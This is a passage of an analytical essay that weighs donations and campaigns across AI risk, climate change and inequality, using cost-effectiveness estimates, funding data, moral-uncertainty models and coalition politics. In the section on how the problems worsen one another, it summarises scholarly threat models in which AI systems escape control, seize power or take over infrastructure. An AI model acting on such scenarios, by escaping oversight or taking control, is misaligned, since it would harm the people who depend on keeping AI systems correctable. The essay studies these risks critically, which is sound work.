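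The figure of 100 depends on the curve. According to a commenter on the *Climate Mitigation is Overlooked by EA* post, GiveWell has set its discount rate using a steeper curve, on which an extra dollar adds 1/*y*^1.59. The ratio between the two people is then 100^1.59, or about 1,500. On a flatter curve, 1/*y*^0.5, the ratio is 10.

All of these curves favour transfers between countries over transfers within a rich one. Under logarithmic utility, an American on $30,000 gains only twice as much from a dollar as one on $60,000, so a dividend from a fund like the one Sanders proposed would do far less good than the same money sent to people living on $600. The formula also leaves out concentrated power, so it offers no guidance to someone who objects to billionaires because they can buy elections.

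### What people already spend

Chatonsky refers to hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into cutting emissions. Such totals normally include private investment in for-profit solar farms, along with public loans and subsidies. Donations are much smaller. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities to donors, says that less than 2% of global philanthropy goes to reducing climate change and that many areas of that work are badly underfunded. It has an interest in saying so, but a donor could reasonably consider research on clean cement neglected even though solar power attracts enormous sums.

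There is no agreed total for spending on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better-documented funders, allocated $34.33 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). That is about $30 million from one source, and it excludes other foundations, government institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies. Company spending is especially hard to count because training a model to follow instructions reliably improves the product and may also reduce risk, and a company's accounts need not separate the two.

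Spending on inequality could mean only foreign aid or all redistribution. According to Gates, money for the world's poorest people was less than 1% of rich countries' budgets even at its peak, and is now falling. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less money over the next five years than over the past five. But governments redistribute far more at home through taxes, pensions and benefits than they do through aid. Inequality between countries therefore looks neglected, while inequality within a rich country may not.

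Dividing one of these numbers by another gives a meaningless ratio because they cover different kinds of spending. If climate spending were $200 billion, it would be nearly 7,000 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants, and logarithmic returns would make the next dollar nearly 7,000 times as valuable in AI. That calculation compares the world's investment in one problem with a single donor's grants in another. A fair comparison would use the same kind of money for both, such as philanthropic grants for policy and research.

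### What extra effort achieves

The firmest evidence is for health programmes in poor countries. Rethink Priorities assumes that it costs about $1,600 to save an adult's life and $2,550 to save the life of a child under five. It derived these figures from the funding thresholds of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, so they reflect the standard a grant must meet, not the audited results of past grants.

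These programmes don't fit neatly under the heading of inequality. A malaria drug that saves a child does a great deal for global poverty but barely changes the distribution of income. A cash transfer changes the distribution directly, but on the logarithmic curve, moving a dollar from someone with an income of $60,000 to someone with an income of $600 only multiplies its value by 100. Coefficient Giving's bar is a return of about 2,000 times the money. If both multiples are measured against a dollar held by someone on a rich-country income, a cash transfer achieves about a twentieth of the bar.

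Rethink Priorities looked at climate funds that back many long shots in policy and technology and expect most to fail. These funds estimate that they avoid a tonne of emissions for $0.50 to $3.50. The median cost of saving a life came to about $10,000, counting only deaths from heat and fossil-fuel air pollution. That is roughly four to six times the cost of saving a life through health programmes. Investments with more certain results, such as carbon capture, were orders of magnitude less cost-effective.

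Climate donations look better when the calculation includes economic damage. Rethink Priorities gave every life the same value and weighted losses with logarithmic utility, which raised the estimated harm from a tonne of emissions to about 1,600 weighted dollars. At a cost of $2 per tonne averted, the return is 800 times. Including tipping points raises it to 1,000. Doubling that to account for slower economic growth gives 2,000, which equals the health bar, and multiplying by five instead gives 5,000. The cost per tonne matters just as much. At $3.50, the initial return falls to about 460 times. At $0.50, it rises to 3,200, which is above the bar before any adjustment for growth.

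The Founders Pledge manager replied that the emissions scenarios alone could exaggerate the harm by a factor of five or more. He noted that his incentives ran the other way, since his fund stands to gain from the study. If he is right about the factor, the return starts at 160 and reaches only 1,000 even with the most generous adjustment for growth. The post's author answered that more optimistic scenarios lowered the social cost in a public calculator by just 15%, from $185 to $158. But the calculator discounts the 22nd century by more than 75%, and the manager was objecting mainly to the scenarios for that century and later.

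Part of this disagreement was about discounting. In the usual formula, the discount rate is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*,

where *δ* is impatience for its own sake, *g* is economic growth and *η* is how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. Rethink Priorities set *δ* to zero, which the manager first took to mean no discounting at all. With logarithmic utility *η* is 1, so growth of 2% still gives a rate of 2%, and a dollar of damage a century from now counts as about 14 cents. Late damage still matters on this approach, but much less than he had assumed.

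Another reader made an objection that I find harder to answer.

If warming can change a country's growth rate, better health and schooling should be able to as well, yet only climate received a multiplier. Rethink Priorities conceded that it had mostly examined climate. A multiplier of two for health would put climate behind again unless the climate multiplier were at least four.

Climate work has also made large-scale progress. According to Gates, the International Energy Agency predicted ten years ago that the world would emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, and it now predicts 30 billion. He credits cheaper solar and wind power, batteries and electric vehicles. This shows that the problem responds to effort, but not how much of the drop in projected emissions any particular grant or subsidy caused.

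Nothing comparable exists for AI risk, where success would mean that a catastrophe did not happen, but it is possible to calculate how large a reduction in risk would match spending on health. At $1,600–2,550 per life saved, $1 billion spent on health saves roughly 390,000 to 625,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, AI safety work would match this if $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 0.005 to 0.008 percentage points. The required reduction seems small, which explains why some donors favour AI even when they count only people alive today. But nobody has measured such a reduction, and a commenter on one of Rethink Priorities' projects notes that people still dispute whether past work on AI risk has done good or harm.

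| Cause | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Chance of extinction within thirty years | 10–20% | Hinton, reported by Chatonsky |
| AI risk | Existing money | About $30 million in 2025, from one funder | JuanGarcia |
| AI risk | Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion needed to match health aid | 0.005–0.008 percentage points | Calculated from costs in Rethink Priorities |
| Climate change | Warming by 2100 | 2.1–2.8°C | UN Environment Programme |
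| Climate change | Damage per tonne of carbon dioxide | $66 to about $1,200 | *Climate Mitigation is Overlooked by EA* |
| Climate change | Existing money | Hundreds of billions of dollars in all | Chatonsky |
| Climate change | Share of global philanthropy | Under 2% | Giving Green |
| Climate change | Return on donations to long-shot funds | 800 to 5,000 times | Rethink Priorities |
| Inequality | Value of a dollar at $600 a year relative to $60,000 | 100 to about 1,500 times | Logarithmic curve; GiveWell's curve in *Climate Mitigation is Overlooked by EA* |
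| Inequality | Existing money for the poorest countries | Under 1% of rich countries' budgets | Gates |
| Inequality | Cost of saving a life through health aid | $1,600–2,550 | Rethink Priorities |

### How the ranking moves

A donor who counts only people alive today and wants good evidence would put health aid first and climate change some way behind. The ranking of AI risk depends on whether the donor believes $1 billion can buy the tiny reduction in risk calculated above.

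Giving weight to future people favours AI risk. Suppose that humanity would survive for 10,000 years with a population of 8 billion if AI did not cause its extinction. The first century would then contain 0.8 trillion years of human life, and the period after year 500 would contain 76 trillion. Even a donor who counts that later period at 1% of its full value adds 0.76 trillion years, almost as much as the first century contains. But this assumes that humanity survives the other dangers it will meet. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% every year, preventing one extinction would add only about 100 years on average. The case for putting the far future first therefore also depends on what effective altruists call the time of perils hypothesis, the belief that risk is unusually high now and will later fall.

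Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes three broad kinds of risk aversion, which can favour different causes. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes has an extra reason to fund work on reducing extinction risk. A donor who dislikes the thought of making no difference will prefer bed nets, as will one who distrusts unknown probabilities.

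Suppose that $10 million could either save 5,000 lives for certain or buy a 1% chance of saving a million. The long shot has twice the expected value. One of Rethink Priorities' risk profiles discounts only the best 2.5% of outcomes. Saving a million lives falls entirely within that 2.5%, so a discount of more than half makes the certain option better. If the threshold were the best 0.5%, half of the long shot's value would count in full, so the long shot would be worth at least 5,000 lives however steep the discount. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the threshold as a judgement call.

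Simulations have the same difficulty with rare outcomes. Rethink Priorities (2023) found in an earlier model that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement pointed out that the model drew 150,000 samples by default, but work on existential risk came out ahead only with billions of samples.

Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive have the most effect on the estimated value of climate work. Health aid saves lives within a few years, but much of the benefit from avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades later. If AI has made poor countries rich by then, they will be able to afford better protection from heat and floods, so each tonne emitted will do less harm. If AI has caused extinction, nobody will be left to benefit. Both possibilities are reasons to value climate work less, but not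 for someone who expects AI to progress slowly.

A donor who expects rapid change may also want to wait to give. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* suggests that a risk-neutral donor should consider saving a decent share of their money, because an AI boom could bring large investment returns and new things to fund. But it advises donors worried about AI safety to give more now, because their money may only be able to help for a short time.

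### Dividing a budget between moral views

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including AI. For each charitable fund, the model simulates the results of extra money thousands or millions of times. It then scores the results under different worldviews (14 in the launch version). Each worldview is a set of assumptions about how much animals and future people count, how to treat risk and how far to trust long-range predictions.

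Each worldview has two discount factors between 0 and 1 for each of six future periods, from the next four years to more than 500 years ahead. One accounts for effects fading over time, and the other for uncertainty about whether distant effects will be good or bad. The launch version also cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% to account for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes today's charities irrelevant. Rethink Priorities got the 40% figure by informally asking several people, some of them at AI laboratories. It has since replaced this cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make that fund's work more effective.

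Raising the cut to the value of non-AI work from 40% to 90% barely increased AI safety's share, even though other work would keep a tenth of its value instead of six tenths, a sixfold fall relative to AI. Under a worldview that dismisses long shots, they are still dismissed when the alternatives get worse. The total for catastrophic risks fell, probably because the cut also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

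The worldviews must then agree on one budget. Giving each moral view some influence over the money, instead of following only the most plausible one, is called worldview diversification. Suppose a donor gives 60% credence to a view on which only health aid matters, at 5 units of good per dollar, and 40% to a view on which only AI risk matters, at 1,000 units. Maximising expected value across the two compares 0.6 × 5 = 3 with 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so all the money goes to AI. Nash bargaining instead treats the views as negotiators and chooses the health share *h* that maximises

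(5*h*)^0.6 × (1,000(1 − *h*))^0.4.

The answer is *h* = 0.6, and it would stay 0.6 even if the second view's estimate were a million units per dollar. Large estimates alone therefore don't give a view the whole budget. But a donor who believes the stakes are that large will think bargaining loses most of the value.

Rethink Priorities now runs six such methods and averages the results, weighted by its confidence in each. With equal confidence in the two methods above, health would get 30% of the budget and AI 70%. The model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more, which accounts for diminishing returns and spreads the money more widely.

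The results depend on who sets the inputs. According to one commenter, the launch version gave 46% to animal welfare. Another worried that many of the researchers had a background in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and few in global health. Rethink Priorities disputed that description and said that publishing the assumptions lets critics challenge them one by one. That reply is fair for any single number, but less so for a model with hundreds of numbers, because outsiders can't easily notice small choices that lean the same way.

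The model can't yet rank the three causes because it doesn't cover climate change, and it treats inequality mainly through the incomes and health of poor people. It also doesn't test bundling. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, but this was a split budget, since recipients did not have to share a message, join a coalition or even know about one another. Moral uncertainty alone is a reason to split a budget, but not to run a joint programme. That would need an estimate of how much work on each cause would help the others, and Rethink Priorities says that its model does not fully capture how funders and grant recipients affect each other.

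### Gates's memo on climate and poverty

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Gates argued in a memo that money meant for climate change was not going to the right things. His three "truths" were that climate change is serious but will not end civilisation, that temperature is not the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity are the best defence against a warmer climate. He wanted governments to protect spending on vaccines and farming and keep investing in making clean technology as cheap as fossil fuels.

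He gave examples of climate policy that hurt the poor. One low-income country banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, and harvests collapsed. Wealthy shareholders pressed development banks to stop financing fossil fuel projects. He thought this barely reduced global emissions but made it harder for poor countries to borrow for power plants. He contrasted these examples with drought-resistant maize, which gave a group of Kenyan farmers 66% more grain.

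Worland (2025) wrote in TIME that the memo "ignited a firestorm". Gates had expected controversy, according to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*. But one climate scholar, the geographer Mike Hulme (2025), restated the three points approvingly in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*: the risk is real but not existential, global temperature is a poor policy target, and a wider set of development goals would serve people and nature better. He had been making similar arguments since at least 2008.

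The cost estimates support Gates on saving lives in the near term, since health aid saves several times as many per dollar. They support him less on economic damage, because if warming slows growth, it also weakens the prosperity he relies on for protection. Rethink Priorities notes that the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have called it "absurd" that standard models leave this effect out.

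Gates also wrote that the world should deal with climate change, disease and poverty in proportion to the suffering they cause. That rule is based only on scale, so it fits poorly with his advice to maximise the impact of every action.

It is also unclear whether money taken from climate projects would reach health programmes. Gates himself attributes the shortage to rich countries cutting aid and poor ones struggling with debt. Within a fixed aid budget, spending more on climate does leave less for health, but a private investor who gives up on a solar farm is unlikely to put the money into health programmes instead.

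### 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI

80,000 Hours went further than Gates in choosing one cause over others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. It would now do little or no research on careers outside AI, though older material would stay online and its job board would still list some other roles.

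Its reasons match the framework closely. It thought that AGI might come soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence laws and norms before they settled. It also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. It accepted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, called the change a bet that might fail, and said that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

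Critics mostly objected to how 80,000 Hours was making its bet on AI. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* says the change might be justified but raises concerns about the lack of transparency and consultation. Another critic complained that an organisation built on comparing causes was in effect declaring the comparison finished. Koehler, replying for 80,000 Hours, wrote that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate goal. That is true, but a goal chosen for practical reasons needs checking from time to time, and that is hard for an organisation that has stopped researching the alternatives.

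A forum user called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated level, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong and set a reasonably high threshold for changing it.

In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible. Early in 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept the same strategy. A delay of a few years doesn't refute the case for working on AI, and may give the work more time to help. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell how long a delay would have to be to refute that case.

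80,000 Hours still considers work on other causes, judging it by how much it would help AI go well rather than how closely it relates to AI. Biosecurity work can qualify because AI could make pandemics more dangerous. Climate change or inequality would qualify only if progress on them made an AI catastrophe less likely.

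## Whether the three problems cause or worsen one another

A problem can make a catastrophe more likely without being a catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a problem a risk factor. A common example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the countries involved might develop or use nuclear and biological weapons. If climate change and inequality are risk factors for an AI catastrophe, or AI is one for them, people who care about only one of these problems have a reason to work on the others. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the effect, which most writers on these links don't estimate.

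### How AI's harms could add up

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, described how existing and near-term AI systems could increase other risks. In one of their examples, rivalry between states turns into an arms race over AI. Developers skip safety work to stay ahead, and eventually one of them builds a system powerful enough to escape control. In another, social media algorithms spread false claims and deepen political divisions, so governments can't agree on how to respond to climate change or a pandemic.

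They drew these paths as a diagram and noted that tension between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance affected only one, a lasting dictatorship. They called any ranking based on the diagram speculative. In the diagram, a path that raises a risk by a millionth looks the same as one that doubles it. The paths also start from AI, so they give someone worried about the climate a reason to care about AI, but not the reverse.

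Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains how the harms might amplify one another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact so that their joint harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks his argument into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. These harms will interact, making the total much worse than if each had occurred alone.
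3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

He assumes that at the start no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI pursues its goals without limit.

Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and concentration of wealth and power. Some of these could combine in pairs, as when hackers steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon. But he relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others.

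Inequality could worsen the other problems in two ways. First, it makes people desperate to join the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of an alienated public. The unrest then weakens the state. Second, rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to reduce AI's harms may notice those harms least. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are. Frequent emergencies exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks.

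Bales thinks a society in this condition could reach catastrophe in several ways. A small group could gain lasting control. Competing companies and governments could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if they already ran much of the economy and people were too divided to resist.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve more study. He deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse, although he mentions that a dramatic AI accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He also notes that, as of early 2025, disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. His argument supports linking AI risk with inequality, but it leaves out AI's effects on the climate.

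*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single source, such as a superintelligent system that takes over the world's infrastructure. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and few people trust what they read or see. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to cooperate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a more equal and trusting world, the same blackout might do serious but temporary harm.

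One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid and its economic effects showed. Covid is good evidence that a shock can become global, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She answers that this is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for dangerous thresholds, but leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

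Inequality matters a great deal to accumulative risk but much less to decisive risk. If a superintelligence could take over within days, narrowing the wage gap beforehand would do little to stop it. Kasirzadeh uses climate change mostly as an analogy, comparing the build-up of AI's harms to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The two risks build up in a similar way, but the analogy is not evidence that one causes the other.

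### Concentrated power as a shared root

Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, connects all three problems. In an interview quoted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups", including big tech and the fossil fuel industry. If he is right, inequality of power causes the other two problems, and working on them without reducing it leaves their cause in place.

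Kemp bases part of his case on the history he covers in his book *Goliath's Curse*. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that power tends to lead to more power, and that early settlements often started out egalitarian, became unequal and then grew unstable. Stanford University (2026) reports his view that democracy makes societies more durable and that more equal societies are more likely to survive crises. *The people's history of collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written after years of reading research on the subject, reaches similar conclusions.

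The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of an event with Kemp, goes further and says rising inequality underlies every major societal collapse. Even if true, this doesn't show how much inequality raises the risk of collapse, because many very unequal societies lasted for centuries. To find out, a historian would have to compare how often equal and unequal societies collapsed when they faced similar wars and droughts. According to his publisher, Penguin, Kemp also thinks past collapses were usually a blessing for most of the population. He expects the next one to be worse because the world is now a single connected system. The history is therefore better evidence that inequality is linked to fragility than to extinction.

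Kemp's account fits advanced AI better than climate change, because only a few companies build advanced AI. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which comes from "the choices of everyone in the world". Kemp could reply that companies shape those choices, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that the organisations doing the most damage to the climate have often spread disinformation about it. But even without the oil lobby, cutting emissions would still require people to replace their boilers, cars and steelworks.

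Competition may be another shared cause, since a company that stops drilling or slows its AI research loses ground to competitors that don't. Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), an interview with Kristian Rönn, discusses climate change and the AI race in terms of competitive pressures that lead people to do harmful things even when doing so threatens long-term stability.

Whether the three problems stem from concentrated power or from competition affects what campaigners should do. If the cause is concentrated power, breaking up a large AI company should help. If it is competition, splitting one company into four could make the race worse, and the remedy is a rule that binds every competitor. Both explanations may be partly true, but a movement that agrees the three problems share a cause could still disagree about what to do.

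### Electricity and emissions

Electricity use is the best-measured link between AI and climate change. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects their use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with facilities designed for AI causing about 75% of the increase. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the world used 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and is projected to use 33,600 in 2030. On these figures, data centres would account for about 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030 and about 9% of its growth from 2025 to 2030.

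The IEA expects emissions from powering data centres to rise by 70% by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Since their electricity use would double over roughly the same period, emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. Emissions also depend heavily on location. By 2030, coal is expected to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres, gas about 60% for American data centres and renewables about 70% for those in the European Union. In August 2026, developers were planning about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as the EU's entire gas capacity. Gas plants can run for decades, so any that are built could keep emitting long after the current AI boom.

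However, the IEA forecast in February 2026 that global emissions from electricity generation would stay roughly flat until 2030 because renewables and nuclear power are growing so quickly (WAM, *IEA*, 2026). Data centres may still do harm, since emissions might have fallen without them. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) says that American coal use rose partly because the Trump administration pushed to delay the closure of coal plants to meet demand from data centres.

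A coal plant emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so as a rough upper limit, data centres using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would emit about 1 billion tonnes a year if all their power came from coal. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, and five years at that rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so five years of all-coal data centres would add about 0.0025°C. That is a small part of climate change, but at Rethink Priorities' starting figure of $195 a tonne, the emissions would still do $195 billion of damage a year.

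AI could also help cut emissions. InfoCom's *IEA* (2025) reports that the agency sees significant opportunities for this, and PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* mentions AI systems that help run electricity grids. To offset even the all-coal figure, AI would have to cut the rest of the world's emissions by about 2.5%. That doesn't seem impossible, but it depends on power companies and factories using AI for this. Oil companies can also use AI to find and extract more oil.

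### Jobs, income and climate damage

AI could affect inequality much more than it affects the climate, but the direction of the effect is less certain. Bales describes how AI might widen income gaps by replacing workers who are already badly paid, making well-paid workers more productive, or shifting income from workers to the owners of capital.

Suppose 60% of a country's income goes to workers and 40% to owners of capital. The richest tenth receives 30% of the pay and 70% of the capital income, which gives it 46% of all income. If automation raises the share going to capital from 40% to 50%, the richest tenth's share of all income rises to 50%, even if nobody's skills or investments have changed.

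This outcome isn't inevitable. AI could make businesses more productive, leading them to hire more people for tasks it can't do, and it could create new kinds of jobs. Bales accepts that these effects could outweigh the losses, though wages might still fall for a while as people retrained. A public wealth fund such as the one Sanders proposed could also spread the income from capital more widely.

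Workers could lose political influence even if their incomes held up, for example if they received generous government payments but could no longer threaten to strike. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could work slowly. AI agents might be more loyal. This loss of influence is more directly connected to AI risk than the wage gap is, because it makes it easier for a small group to take control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes AI companies, their chip suppliers and the governments that host them becoming much more capable than everyone else.

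AI could also widen the gap between countries. American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models, while many poor countries depend on demand for their workers' labour, which AI could reduce. The effect of climate change on this gap is better established, but data centres would contribute at most about 2.5% of the emissions that cause future damage, even if they ran entirely on coal. If the effect on inequality is proportional to emissions, AI's electricity use would account for no more than that share of it. For poor countries, AI's effect on jobs is therefore a greater concern than its emissions.

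Links also run in the opposite direction. As Gates argued, prosperity protects people from heat and floods, so reducing poverty is a form of climate policy. Climate change might also increase AI risk by exhausting governments with repeated disasters. This link is the most speculative. It would follow from Bales's general mechanism, though he applies that mechanism only to harms from AI.

### What a risk factor is worth

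Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and inequality has multiplied it by 1.2. Without that effect, the risk would be 10% / 1.2, or about 8.3%. Removing the effect of inequality would therefore lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points. More generally, if the current risk is *p* and the risk factor multiplies it by *m*, removing the factor lowers the risk by

*p* × (1 − 1/*m*).

A fall of 1.7 points would be a major achievement, but it might also be very expensive. If removing the whole effect cost $1 trillion, each $1 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0017 points on average. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is only a fifth to a third of the 0.005 to 0.008 points needed to match health aid. If direct work on AI safety could achieve 0.01 points per $1 billion, it would reduce the risk about six times as much for the same money.

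Reducing inequality would also help the people who received the money, so the $1 trillion might still be well spent. But most of the argument for spending it would then have to come from the value of reducing inequality itself.

Different assumptions can easily reverse the result. If $100 billion were enough, each $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.017 points, more than the direct work would. Limits on the power of AI companies might cost far less public money than large transfers of income, although they could be very hard to pass.

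A risk factor can also affect several catastrophes at once. If the risks were 10% from AI, 3% from pandemics and 1% from nuclear war, and inequality had made each 1.2 times as high as it would otherwise be, removing its effect would lower the three risks by about 2.3 points in total. But inequality might affect only part of AI risk. If 8 of the 10 points came from decisive takeovers that would happen regardless of inequality, removing its effect on the other 2 would lower AI risk by only about 0.3 points.

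Now suppose a donor could also halve the risk through direct work on AI safety:

| Action | Risk afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the effect of inequality | 8.3% | 1.7 points |
| Halve the risk directly | 5% | 5 points |
| Do both | 4.2% | 5.8 points |

The two actions' separate effects add up to a 6.7-point reduction in risk, but taking both lowers it by only 5.8 points, because each leaves less risk for the other to reduce.

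The same can happen in a polycrisis. Suppose two problems would each do 10 units of harm alone but 40 together. Solving either one removes 30 units, and solving the other afterwards removes only 10. If problems make each other worse, that is a good reason to solve one of them, probably the one that is cheaper to solve, but not necessarily to work on both.

### From interacting problems to one programme

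The case for joint work is stronger when one problem prevents people from solving another. Kemp makes this argument in Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), saying that the world already has the technical means to solve arms races and make economies more transparent, and that the obstacle is power. Suppose an AI safety law would lower the risk from 10% to 6%, but has only a 10% chance of passing because AI companies lobby against it. Its expected benefit is 0.4 percentage points. If curbing the companies' influence raised the chance of passing to 40%, the expected benefit would be four times as large, at 1.6 points.

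These efforts complement each other, but they don't require a single programme. One group could campaign for limits on political donations while another drafted the safety law, and neither would have to mention the other's cause. The argument also depends on company influence being the main obstacle to the law. If legislators were rejecting it because they doubted the risk or feared falling behind China, curbing lobbyists might change little.

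Problems that interact may still need different solutions. Michael Bess of Vanderbilt University argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI all require global action. But he proposes decarbonisation and carbon dioxide removal for climate change, global regulation for pandemics, and control over how the technology develops for AI. An international agreement on one problem could build trust that helps with the others, but negotiators would still have to write separate rules.

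Some solutions conflict. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to electricity grids, and WAM reports that better technology and rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect soon. That would help the climate. But the IEA also says that grid connection delays are slowing the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable, so someone who wants more time to make AI safe might prefer the delays.

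Economic growth reduces poverty and helps people survive heatwaves, but it raises emissions wherever energy still comes from fossil fuels, and it provides more money to build advanced AI. Faster progress in AI might bring better batteries and higher productivity but leave less time for safety research.

Reducing AI risk can conflict with reducing inequality of power, even though the case for a shared root is strongest for these two problems. If developers release powerful AI models for anyone to use, a few companies will find it harder to monopolise them, but more people may be able to use them to make biological weapons. Government restrictions on access have the opposite effects. Bales counts both monopoly and the spread of weapons among the harms that could lead to catastrophe.

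Supporters of bundling can reply that these conflicts are why people should plan for the problems together, since separate programmes would ignore the harm they did to one another. Kasirzadeh offers a version of this argument for AI. She thinks decisive risks need central control, like the control of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many bodies that each monitor one part of society. She would combine the two in a tiered system whose members share information. Kemp's account suggests that a powerful central agency could itself become dangerous. He thinks large-scale democracy is technically easy, so he might answer that citizens should control the agency. But building new democratic institutions takes time, which people who expect AGI within a decade may not think they have.

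Bales tentatively suggests concentrating on solutions that would help against many harms, such as limiting concentrated power and protecting society's ability to discuss problems and cooperate. These are probably the best candidates for a joint programme, although he doesn't claim to have shown that they are worth the cost. Many other conflicts need only a little coordination. For example, a government doesn't need to merge its climate and AI budgets to let wind farms connect to the grid before data centres, which would help the climate without speeding up AI.

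## Arguments for broad coalitions and for single-issue campaigns

Campaigners who agree that AI risk, climate change and inequality are connected still have to decide whose demands go into a bill and which groups campaign together. Joining forces can pass a law where two separate bills would have failed, but it can also defeat a bill that would have passed on its own.

### Two votes in a chamber of 100

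Logrolling means trading votes so that groups with different priorities can pass a joint package. Imagine a legislature of 100 members in which 30 care most about passing an AI regulation bill, 30 care most about passing a climate bill, and 40 oppose both. The first two groups mildly dislike each other's bills, so each bill alone gets 30 votes and fails. If the sponsors combine the bills, the package gets 60 votes and passes.

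If members of both groups value their own bill at 10 and the other group's at −3, the package is worth 7 to each of them, while separate bills would get them nothing. If the AI group instead valued the climate bill at −12, the package would be worth −2 to its members. They would vote against it, and the climate group would be back to 30 votes.

The groups could instead promise to support each other's bills on different days. But whichever group won first would be tempted to break its promise, because the later vote would only bring it a loss of 3. Putting both bills into one text removes that temptation, but the resulting law can still do more harm than good. The 60 supporters gain 420 between them, and if each of the 40 opponents loses 15, the losses come to 600.

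Now suppose AI rules alone have 55 supporters, drawn from both parties. The sponsors add climate measures, which lose them 25 votes and gain them 5. That leaves 35, and the bill fails. The 25 who left still want AI rules, but they oppose the climate measures more strongly than they support the rules.

Whether a joint bill gains or loses votes therefore depends on how strongly each group dislikes the other's demands compared with how much it wants its own. Sponsors have some control over this, since money for power lines probably offends fewer people than a carbon tax. Their starting support also matters, because a bill with 30 votes needs partners to pass, while one with 55 already has a majority it could lose. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, a bill with 55 supporters would still need five more, but an addition that drove away 25 of them would raise that number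 to 30.

### One remedy for several harms

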